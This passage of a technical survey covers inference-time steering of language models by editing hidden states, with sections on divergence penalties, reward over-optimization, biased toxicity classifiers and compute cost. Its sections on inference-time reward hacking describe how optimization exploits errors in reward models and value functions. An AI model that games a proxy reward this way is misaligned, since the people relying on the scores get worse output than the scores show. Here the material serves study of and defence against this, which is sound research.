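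Neither safeguard undoes the edits to the cache. The mixture affects only the choice of each token, so the edited keys and values still influence later tokens. The KL penalty is computed only on the next-token distribution, so it doesn't penalize an edit for harm that appears ten tokens later.

Even with these safeguards, human ratings of fluency fell by three quarters of a point when PPLM steered sentiment without ranking. The text also became more repetitive, with the measure of distinct words falling from 0.37 to 0.33 and that of distinct word pairs from 0.75 to 0.70. Repetition lowers perplexity, which may be why perplexity did not reveal the loss of fluency.

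### Small steps in RE-Control

RE-Control has no KL penalty. Kong and colleagues instead keep its edits small by limiting the step size and the number of steps.

To see what happens without such limits, they varied the step size and the number of steps for Vicuna-7B on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. The average reward rose and then fell as the step size grew, and it rose, fell and rose again as the number of steps grew. With strong enough edits, diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero.

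Diversity here is the fraction of two-word sequences in the response that are distinct, multiplied by the same fractions for three-word and four-word sequences. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 0.125. A score near zero means the model is repeating itself with almost no variation.

Kong and colleagues interpret the collapse as over-optimization. The repetition could arise because the edit outweighs the original hidden state after many steps. If different states all move toward the same maximum of the value function, the output layer receives nearly the same vector at every token and gives high probability to the same few words, whatever the model has just written.

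They chose the settings by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence, which gives fluency only limited protection. For unsteered Vicuna on HH-RLHF, diversity and coherence add up to about 1.4. A setting that reduced both to zero would still score higher than no steering if it raised the average reward by more than 1.4 points. This did not happen in their main experiments, but it could with a reward model whose scores vary widely. Oozeer and colleagues' search for the largest coherent step in K-Steering is a more direct safeguard, because it checks the text itself.

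A later test of RE-Control by other researchers did find collapsed text. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, the study that introduced AISP, tuned a learning rate for RE-Control and otherwise kept the settings in its released code. These are the results on HH-RLHF with two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus:

| Language model and reward model | Diversity, best-of-N | Diversity, AISP | Diversity, RE-Control | Coherence, RE-Control |
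|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraRM | 0.743 | 0.797 | 0.781 | 0.619 |
| Vicuna-7B, UltraRM | 0.861 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-3-4B, UltraRM | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.347 | 0.393 |
| Llama-3-8B, Eurus | 0.702 | 0.759 | 0.282 | 0.084 |
| Vicuna-7B, Eurus | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Eurus | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

With Eurus, RE-Control's text collapsed for all three language models. RE-Control's edits grow with the scale of the reward, and Eurus's scores are on a much larger scale than UltraRM's, so the edits may have been too large. That can't be the whole explanation, because RE-Control's diversity stayed above 0.79 in all six tests on the other dataset, SHP, including the three that used Eurus.

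RE-Control can also steer too little. On 100 SHP prompts, the AISP study estimated a KL divergence of only 0.172 between RE-Control's distribution over whole responses and the unsteered model's, so RE-Control had hardly changed the model's behavior. Its average reward was poor, at −9.30. Settings that suit one combination of model, data and reward model can therefore steer too much or too little on another.

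### AISP: random edits weighted by reward

AISP, short for adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits, edits the same hidden state as RE-Control but needs neither a value function nor a gradient. It keeps a mean edit û for each position in the response, starting at zero, and improves these means over several rounds:

1. For each of 32 trial responses, AISP draws a random edit v for every position from a bell curve centred on that position's mean.
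2. The language model writes the 32 responses with these edits. It always takes the most likely token, so the responses differ only because the edits do.
3. The reward model scores the finished responses.
4. The new mean for each position is a weighted average of the 32 edits there, with more weight on edits from responses that scored well.

After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses. The weight of response i is proportional to

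exp( rᵢ/λ − (1 − α)/σ² · Σ û · vᵢ )

where rᵢ is the reward, σ² is the variance of the random edits and the sum runs over positions. With λ = 0.3, a typical setting for UltraRM, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets about 28 times the weight, so a few good responses largely determine the next round.

The second term in the exponent discourages long edits. It comes from a KL divergence between the distributions of the random edits, and this divergence is proportional to the squared length of the means. In the experiments α was between 0.999 and 0.99999, so AISP applied this penalty at no more than a thousandth of its full strength.

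In the twelve combinations of models, datasets and reward models, AISP's average reward was 1.5 to 7.9 points higher than RE-Control's. Much of that gap must come from selection, since AISP picks the best of 1,024 responses by reward. Best-of-N with the same number of responses is a fairer comparison. AISP beat standard best-of-N in all twelve combinations, but by only 0.02 to 1.04 points. GPT-4 also compared responses from the two methods, judging 100 pairs in each of three trials per combination. It preferred AISP's more often in nine combinations and best-of-N's in one, and the other two were ties.

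Much of AISP's divergence from the original model did not improve the reward. On 100 SHP prompts, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the KL divergence to about a seventh, from 140.9 to 19.3, while the reward rose slightly, from −2.15 to −2.12. Reducing the divergence further did eventually lower the reward, which was −3.37 at the setting with the lowest divergence, 2.98.

### Why the length of an edit is a poor measure of harm

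RE-Control's objective and AISP's weights both penalize the squared length of an edit, which treats every direction in the hidden state as equally risky. But an edit u to the pre-logit state affects the text only through Wu, the change in the token scores, and edits of the same length can have very different effects.

An edit that raises the score of every token by 1 has no effect on the text, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Another edit of the same length, which raises half of the scores by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, multiplies the odds of the raised group over the lowered group by 7.4.

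An edit's effect also depends on the tokens' current probabilities. Raising a token's score by 1 changes the distribution a lot if the token has a probability of one half, but hardly at all if its probability is one in a million. An edit that is harmless in the middle of a set phrase, where one continuation is almost certain, may therefore be harmful at the start of a new sentence.

### The Fisher penalty

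In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the length of the edit with an estimate of how far it moves the token probabilities. They call their method Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO).

The estimate follows from the definition of KL divergence. Let δ = Wu be the change in the token scores. The edited distribution is q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(δ(v)), which gives

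KL(q‖p) = E_q[δ] − log E_p[exp(δ)]

where E_q and E_p are averages weighted by the edited and the original probabilities. For a small edit, each part has a simple approximation:

E_q[δ] ≈ E_p[δ] + Var_p(δ)

log E_p[exp(δ)] ≈ E_p[δ] + ½ Var_p(δ)

Here Var_p(δ) is the variance of the score changes under the original probabilities. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Var_p(δ) = ½ uᵀFu

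with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W. F is called the Fisher information matrix, and diag(p) is a matrix with the token probabilities on its diagonal. Raising every score by the same amount produces no variance and therefore no penalty. Changes to very unlikely tokens count for little because the variance weights each token by its probability.

In the three-token example, the output rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the tokens start with equal probabilities. The edits (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same length. The first changes the scores by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.02. The second changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, with a variance of 0.0067. Half the variance gives penalties of 0.01 and 0.0033, so the first edit's penalty is three times the second's, whereas a penalty on length would be the same for both.

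The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of its per-token divergences, averaged over the texts that the steered model might write. An edit at one token therefore also affects this sum indirectly, because a different word changes the context for later words. Estimates of this indirect effect from samples are noisy, and MISVO leaves it out. Entesari and colleagues prove that for small edits and a fixed response length, the gradient of the whole divergence differs from that of their penalty only by terms that shrink with the square of the edit's size.

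MISVO also calculates F only once, from the first batch of responses, which the model generates before any edits. It averages F over the contexts that occur at each position. The gradient of the penalty is Fu. Without building the full matrix, the software can compute Fu by multiplying u by W, adjusting the result with the token probabilities and then multiplying by Wᵀ.

### How MISVO finds its edits

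Like AISP, MISVO keeps one edit for each position in the response and improves them over several rounds. Each round samples 16 or 32 responses from the steered model and scores them with the reward model. MISVO then estimates the gradient of the average reward with REINFORCE, the algorithm that the PPLM researchers had considered too slow for their purpose. For the edit at position t, the estimate is the average over responses of

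(Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) · (row of W for the token drawn at t − mean row)

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and R̄ᵢ is the average reward of the other responses in the batch. The mean row weights every token's row by its current probability, as in the gradient for a bag of words. If a response scored better than the others, the edit moves toward the tokens in it. If it scored worse, the edit moves away from them.

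Suppose that in the three-token example, one sampled response contains token 1 and has a reward of 3, while another contains token 2 and has a reward of 1. Subtracting the other response's reward from each gives 2 and −2. The mean row is (0, 0), so the gradient estimate is half of 2 · (1, 0) − 2 · (0, 1), which is (1, −1). With MISVO's step size of 0.1, the first edit is (0.1, −0.1).

The full update is

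u ← u + η (g − λFu)

where g is the estimated reward gradient, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Entesari and colleagues use η = 0.1 and λ = 1. When the rounds end, MISVO returns the highest-scoring response it has seen.

MISVO doesn't need a value function, because the reward model scores only complete responses. The reward also doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be, for example, the share of software tests that a program passes. But MISVO has to generate hundreds of responses to answer one prompt.

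MISVO and AISP tie each edit to a token position. Within a round, the edit at the twelfth token is the same whatever the first eleven tokens are. Both methods get feedback only between rounds, not at each token as PPLM and RE-Control do.

### Rewards under MISVO

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with AISP and best-of-N, giving all three the same number of responses per prompt: 256 for the two smallest models and 1,024 for the two largest. On 500 SHP prompts, they recorded the reward of the best response each method found. On 120 programming problems from a set called MBPP+, they recorded the percentage of tests passed by the best program. These are averages over three runs, with the better of two AISP settings for programming:

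| Model and task | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, SHP | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SHP | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 (14B), SHP | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, programming | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, programming | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO had the highest average in five rows and tied with best-of-N in one, which Entesari and colleagues count as a sixth win. On programming, MISVO's lead was about as large as the variation between its runs, which had standard deviations of 2.7 points for LFM2.5 and 2.1 for Gemma. Its lead on SHP was more consistent, but Llama was a clear exception.

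MISVO's diversity and coherence were close to those of best-of-N, so its higher rewards did not come with a collapse like the one in RE-Control's sweep. For LFM2.5 on SHP, the average reward of each MISVO batch kept rising from round to round, while AISP's fell in the later rounds. Oversteering could explain this decline, although Entesari and colleagues note that one can't identify the cause from the average alone.

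### How far the edits moved the model

Entesari and colleagues also measured the KL divergence directly, on 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5. They took responses written by the unsteered model, compared the edited and original next-token distributions at every position, and added up the divergences:

| Method | Reward | Length of edits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
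| Same method, no penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on estimated KL | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty reduced the KL divergence by 71%, from 162.2 to 47.5, while shortening the edits by only 28%. For small edits in a fixed direction, the divergence is proportional to the square of the edit's length, so shortening alone would have reduced it to about 83. The rest of the reduction suggests the penalty also turned the edits toward less disruptive directions.

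AISP's edits were more than five times as long as the unpenalized ones but caused less than twice the divergence. This is further evidence that an edit's length is a poor guide to the divergence it causes. Averages of random edits probably move the hidden states a lot in directions that have little effect on the token scores.

MISVO also had the highest reward in this test, but its lead of roughly 0.3 over the unpenalized version is uncertain. Rewards varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 3, so an average over 100 prompts has an uncertainty of about the same size as that lead. The difference in KL divergence is much larger than the variation in KL divergence between prompts.

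The penalty on estimated KL limited KL less effectively than the Fisher penalty did. Noise in the KL penalty's gradient may be responsible, but Entesari and colleagues did not determine the cause. They also tried recalculating F from the steered model's responses in each round. In a single run on SHP, this lowered the reward from 9.26 to 9.06 or less, so there is no sign that estimating F only once hurts.

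With the penalty on squared length, the model stayed very close to its original behaviour but earned less reward than with best-of-N, probably just because the penalty was too strong. A fair comparison would adjust both penalties to allow the same divergence before comparing rewards, which this experiment did not do.

Best-of-N with 256 responses can make any given response at most 256 times as likely, so its divergence over whole responses can't exceed log 256, or about 5.5. MISVO's divergence of 47.5 is more than eight times that limit, though it is a somewhat different quantity because it adds up next-token divergences along unsteered text. MISVO disturbs the model less than AISP or unpenalized steering does, but far more than best-of-N.

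### Limits of MISVO

The approximation behind the Fisher penalty holds only for small edits. If the edits in the three-token example are made ten times as long, to (1, 1) and (1, −1), the penalty gives 1 and 0.33. The true divergences are 0.31 and 0.27, so the large difference between the divergences of the smaller edits has almost disappeared.

In this example the penalty is too high, but it can also be far too low. If an edit raises only the score of a token whose probability is one in a million, and raises it by 15, the token's probability jumps to 77% and the true divergence is about 10. The Fisher penalty is only 0.0001, because the formula still weights the token by its original probability. A restraint should prevent edits from pushing such implausible words into the text. Limiting which tokens the software may draw, as DExperts does, would cover this case.

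Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish whether the text is better. On SHP, the main result was measured with the same reward model that guided the edits. Diversity detects repetition, and coherence detects whether the response is on topic, but neither would reveal a clumsy sentence or a false claim. They report no ratings from people or from an independent model. KL divergence measures any change, including improvements, so a low value doesn't guarantee good text.

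MISVO also takes longer and uses more memory than best-of-N. Entesari and colleagues left RE-Control out of their comparison, citing its weak results in the AISP study and the resources needed to run it. So they did not test whether the Fisher penalty would help a method guided by a value function. RE-Control computes a separate edit for each token, so it could calculate F from the token probabilities at that step instead of averaging over the contexts of earlier responses.

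## How edits exploit errors in the guiding model

A penalty on divergence limits how much an edit can change the text, but it applies equally to good and bad changes. Only the guiding model distinguishes them, and it is a trained network that is sometimes wrong. Gradient ascent moves the hidden state in the direction that raises the network's score fastest, and the score may rise because of an error in the network rather than an improvement in the text.

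### Why gradient ascent climbs errors

Suppose a learned value function is f(h) = V(h) + e(h), where V is the true expected reward and e is the error. A steering method follows the gradient of f, which is ∇V + ∇e, and cannot separate the two parts. Suppose also that ∇e is at right angles to ∇V and r times as long. A small edit u = α(∇V + ∇e) then has these effects:

predicted gain = (∇V + ∇e) · u = α(1 + r²)‖∇V‖²

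true gain = ∇V · u = α‖∇V‖²

The predicted gain is 1 + r² times the true gain, or ten times when r = 3. For example, if ∇V = (1, 0), ∇e = (0, 3) and α = 0.1, the edit α(∇V + ∇e) is (0.1, 0.3), which raises the prediction by 1 and the true value by 0.1.

A natural starting assumption is that the error's gradient is perpendicular to the true gradient, because two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A perpendicular error wastes most of the edit but doesn't lower the true value. If each step has a fixed length, r = 3 leaves 32% of the gain that a perfect guide would give. But errors can also point against the true gradient. With ∇e = (−2, 3), the edit becomes (−0.1, 0.3), which lowers the true value by 0.1 while still raising the prediction by 1.

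A value function can be accurate and still have a misleading gradient, because it is trained to predict values, while steering uses the slope of those predictions. The worst errors lie in directions where the training data barely vary. Suppose one number in the hidden state always stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in ordinary text, and the network gives it a weight of 3 when the right weight is 0. This shifts predictions on ordinary text by at most 0.3. But if an edit moves the number to 5, the prediction rises by 15, even though the number should have no effect.

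The same factor appears when a reward model selects among finished responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has r times the standard deviation of the true reward, each extra point of score adds an average of 1/(1 + r²) points of true reward. With r = 3, a response that scores ten points above average has a true reward only about one point above average. Selecting for higher scores under this kind of noise never lowers the true reward on average, so a fall must have another cause, such as responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

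### A number that the output layer ignores

Adding a third number to the pre-logit state in the earlier three-token example shows another way an edit can raise a prediction without any benefit. The output rows are now (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), so the third number has no effect on any token's score. Suppose the value function is f(z) = z₁ + 2z₃. Its gradient is (1, 0, 2), and one step of size 1 from z = (0, 0, 0) raises the prediction by 5. The change in z₁ accounts for 1 point and raises the first token's probability from 0.333 to 0.665, as before. The change in z₃ accounts for the other 4 points but doesn't affect the token probabilities. An edit of (0, 0, 5) would raise the prediction by 10 without changing any token's probability.

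The network could have learned to use z₃ because the information there helps predict the reward. Earlier layers may have stored something about the question in z₃, and the residual stream still carries it at the last layer.

A real output matrix may have directions that hardly affect the probabilities, even though it is unlikely to have a column of zeros. The Fisher penalty that Entesari and colleagues use barely restrains edits in those directions. MISVO doesn't need the penalty to restrain them, because its reward gradient is built from the rows of the output matrix and has almost no component in those directions. PPLM has similar protection, since its released code lets an edit raise the score only by changing the next-token distribution. RE-Control lacks this protection because its gradient comes from the value network alone, regardless of whether the output layer uses the parts of the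 hidden state being changed.

### Predicting reward and causing it

A hidden state can predict reward without causing it, as in the earlier example of an edit that makes a rude opening look polite. Question difficulty can mislead a value function in the same way. If the model answers easy questions better, the value function will correctly assign them higher values, but an edit that makes a hard question look easy doesn't make the question any easier. The edited model may even answer worse, for instance by skipping steps the question needs.

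Gao and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting longer answers then raises the score without making them more informative.

Data from an unsteered model can't show which features of a state cause the reward, because nobody has changed one feature while holding the text fixed. Researchers could test this by stopping many responses halfway, editing the hidden states in a random half of them, letting the model finish them all, and comparing the average rewards of the two groups. If the value function predicts a gain of 2 points and the measured gain is 0.2, most of the predicted gain reflects correlation. The grid-navigation network that Poupart and colleagues steered showed the same gap on a smaller scale, since its classifier recognized the upper route but could not make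 the network take it.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

The best evidence of how a guide's errors affect real text comes from toxicity classifiers. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make a model with 1.4 billion weights less toxic: filtering its training data, rejecting toxic outputs, and PPLM. They drew 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API. PPLM reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 25%. This effect is between the large one Gehman and colleagues found and the negligible one Liu and colleagues found. Combining all three methods reduced the share to 1%.

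Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. On average, the raters agreed with the classifier that the detoxified models were less toxic. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

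False alarms make up a larger share of the classifier's flags after detoxification partly because there are fewer toxic texts left to flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the classifier flags 45 of those and 15 harmless ones, so 75% of its flags are right. If detoxification removes nine tenths of the toxic texts and leaves the rest unchanged, the classifier will flag four or five toxic texts and the same 15 harmless ones, so at most a quarter of its flags will be right. A high share of false alarms doesn't prove that the methods exploited the classifier, but it does mean that lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

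Dialect is one source of false alarms. Welbl and colleagues gave two of their models tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English, the dialect more typical of white Americans:

| Model and dialect of the prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation (classifier) | Average toxicity, from 0 to 1 (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, African-American English | 72% | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered, White-aligned English | 59% | 0.10 |
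| Filtered, African-American English | 22% | 0.02 |
| Filtered, White-aligned English | 14% | 0.04 |

The two columns measure different things, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. For both models, the classifier detected more toxicity after the African-American English prompts. People found no clear difference, but 100 samples per row may be too few to reveal a small one.

A method that follows such a classifier will steer away from the dialect as well as the toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with PPLM and three other methods on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. They first measured the steered models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".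 It also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering with GeDi widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. GeDi reweights tokens with a small language model, much as DExperts does. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the highest strength they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

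Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. All the methods reduced toxicity, but their text was less fluent, less on topic and less consistent in style when the prompt was in African-American English. For example, when given both versions of a tweet about confronting a disrespectful man, PPLM continued the White-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone" and the African-American English version with an unrelated remark about heaven and Michigan.

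Training the classifiers on online comments and testing on tweets probably caused some of the rise in perplexity, but that affects both dialects and doesn't explain the difference between them. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. In the derivation's terms, ∇e here points consistently away from certain groups of speakers, and more labels of the same kind would only make the classifier learn this error more precisely.

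### Over-optimizing a reward

Researchers had noticed for years that a language model's text could get worse as its reward-model score rose, but human ratings cost too much to measure the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and used its preferences to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either fine-tuning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold model's score for its text.

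The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N, the gold score's change followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it held up in a later test with up to 60,000.

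Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall. A larger language model made little difference, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their gold model is itself a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

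√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve. Moving a distance K from a model that ignores reward can raise the reward by at most about √(2K) standard deviations. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

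More data therefore raises the limit on the gain very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the limit by only 41%. Once the divergence exceeds about log M, further optimization mostly fits the proxy's errors. By that standard, the divergences of MISVO (47.5) and AISP (303.9) are very large. But the rule gives only a rate of growth, not an exact limit, so the comparison can't prove that either method over-optimized.

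Over-optimization also occurs without training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In one experiment, a proxy agreed with the true reward everywhere except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. If the faulty region is the top 5%, a single response has a 5% chance of falling in it, and the best of 50 has a 92% chance. The true reward therefore rose and then fell as N grew. The same pattern appeared in some runs with proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons.

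Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-N sampling with an eight-billion-weight Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, where the right answers are known. As they increased N from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing. In their main results, best-of-64 still reached 52.5%, compared with 44.1% for single responses.

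Lin and Zhang's own method also follows a gradient, but uses it to choose tokens. Where the language model is uncertain, the method computes the gradient of a reward model with respect to the tokens, inserts the token the gradient indicates, and has the language model continue from there. It tries a few such continuations and keeps the best. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of tries per position increased to eight. Following a reward gradient therefore doesn't have to cause over-optimization, at least when the search is short and every step uses real tokens.

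*CoRe* (2026), a study of video generation, comes closer to RE-Control because its reward model scores internal representations instead of finished videos. The study froze this reward model and trained a video generator against it, while also training the generator on real videos to keep it stable. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but a measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Without the real videos, the output began to blur at around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Training changes the generator's weights permanently, so edits to a language model's hidden states may not fail in the same way or as quickly.

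### How small errors compound

A value function guides every token, so its errors can add up over a response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves this for token reweighting, using a toy language of three letters, a, b and c. The base model writes each letter with equal probability, and a text succeeds if it contains no c. A perfect value function would lead to equal numbers of a's and b's.

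Now suppose the learned value is 10% too high for every text that ends in the letter a. Reweighting then picks a with a probability of 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A text of 10 letters has an average of 5.2 a's instead of 5, which is hard to notice because the number typically varies by 1.6. A text of 1,000 letters has an average of 524 instead of 500, and the typical variation is 16. Relative to the typical variation, the distortion grows with the square root of the length. Every text still succeeds, so a test that counted only successes would not detect the distortion.

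Timing errors can be worse. In another example, the value function is correct but one token late, so it gives every candidate for the next token the same value. Reweighting then has no effect, even though no prediction is off by more than a factor of two.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it assigns a weight to every possible move:

- adding a token has a weight equal to the token's original probability times the learned value of the longer text;
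- deleting the last token has a weight equal to the learned value of the current text.

Half the time, VGB leaves the text unchanged. Otherwise, it picks a move at random according to these weights. If the estimated value of a text is 10% too high, VGB is more likely to enter that text but also more likely to back out of it, and over many steps the two effects cancel. If VGB also has access to the exact reward of finished texts, it produces them with the right probabilities despite errors in the values of partial texts.

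In the proof, the number of steps VGB needs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many steps. VGB's measured benefits on a real language model were modest. When a half-billion-weight Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with reweighting.

The guarantee does not extend to hidden-state edits because it depends on an exact balance between the weights for adding and deleting a token, and RE-Control computes no such weights. In PPLM, deleting a token would also mean restoring the cache as it was before the edits. The paper also shows that errors do not compound if the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, which may be more useful for steering. RE-Control's training encourages this, but a network trained on limited data will satisfy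 the equation only approximately.

### Conservative training

A conservative value function predicts low values for states unlike those in its training data, so moving a hidden state toward them does not raise its predicted value. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimization of reward models.

The closest remedy that researchers have tried for hidden-state edits is the regularizer in *Pref-CTRL*. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, the margin loss alone lowered the win rate, and adding the regularizer reversed that drop. But the regularizer applies only to unedited states, so it doesn't directly limit the value assigned to edited ones.

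A more direct approach would be to include edited states in the training data. Researchers could add random edits, let the model finish each response, and train the value function on the resulting rewards. In the ignored-number example, changing z₃ would have no effect on the rewards, so its weight would fall toward zero. Repeating the training with responses from the steered model would help similarly. For fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

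### Ensembles

Another defence is to train several guiding models and follow their average gradient. If m value functions have unrelated errors, the squared length of the average error gradient falls from r² to r²/m (in units where ∇V has length 1). With r = 3 and m = 5, the predicted gain is 2.8 times the true gain, compared with 10 times for a single function.

Errors that the functions share do not average out. If each pair of error gradients has a correlation of 0.5, five functions reduce the ratio only to 6.4, and adding more can never bring it below 5.5. For example, five toxicity classifiers trained on the same mislabelled tweets would all steer the language model away from African-American English. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines reward models during generation, finds that the best weights depend on both the quality of each model and the correlations between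 models, though its experiments are only a proof of concept.

PPLM, K-Steering, RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and MISVO each use a single guiding model. An ensemble would be easiest to add to RE-Control, whose value network is small compared with the language model.

### Early stopping

Early stopping is the most common defence for hidden-state edits. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL both limit the number and size of their steps. In a test of Pref-CTRL with Hermes-3 on HH-RLHF, the average reward was highest with a step size of about 0.5 and 100 steps per token, and larger values of either lowered it. Small deviations from these settings reduced the reward only slightly.

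That test measured the reward with UltraRM, which had also supplied the value function's training targets. It can therefore detect when edits exploit differences between the value function and UltraRM, but not when they exploit UltraRM's own errors. Finding the best place to stop requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues use one in their algorithm HedgeTune. It chooses settings, such as the N in best-of-N, using a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger but more expensive judge, and the user needs them only once.

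HedgeTune relies on a proof that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization increases. Hidden-state edits may not follow this pattern. In Kong and colleagues' sweep, the average reward rose, fell and rose again as the number of steps grew, so a search that stopped at the first peak could miss a better setting.

A KL penalty may have the same effect as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. MISVO's results on SHP don't show whether its Fisher penalty does better, because the reward model that guided the edits also scored them.

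### An evaluator that did not guide the edit

An independent evaluator can reveal over-optimization, though it doesn't prevent it. Researchers have used this check on hidden-state edits from the start. Dathathri and colleagues used human annotators and a second classifier, and *Pref-CTRL* used three language models as judges. Without those judges, the margin loss alone would have looked like an improvement for Vicuna on HH-RLHF.

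An evaluation model may not be independent of the guiding model, even when the two are separate. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, one classifier rejected toxic outputs and a separate model, Perspective API, scored the results. Both had been trained on online comments, and human raters were needed to show how many of the remaining high scores were false alarms. An evaluator also stops being independent once researchers use it to choose the step size or the stopping point, so the final test needs an evaluator that wasn't used for those choices.

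## Compute cost

A transformer uses nearly every weight once for each token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about N multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per token. A backward pass that computes gradients for the hidden states, but not for the weights, takes about N more. These counts exclude attention to earlier tokens, which adds little when the text is short. They give a rough ranking of the steering methods, but running times also depend heavily on the software.

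### PPLM's passes through the language model

When the attribute model is a word list, Dathathri and colleagues repeat PPLM's update three times per token. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass, and a final forward pass gives the edited distribution, for a total of 7N. The first forward pass comes before any edit, so it also gives the original distribution used in the KL penalty and the mixture.

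Steering with a discriminator takes much more compute. Each of its ten repetitions runs both the newest token and the blended next token through the language model, then backpropagates through both passes. This takes 4N multiply-adds per repetition and 41N per token. For the 345-million-weight GPT-2, the total is about 14 billion multiply-adds per token, twice what an unsteered seven-billion-weight model needs. The attribute model itself adds almost nothing to this total.

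The repetitions must also run one after another, because each starts from the edit the previous one produced. A faster GPU shortens each pass, but adding more GPUs doesn't help much.

### GeDi: scoring every token in two passes

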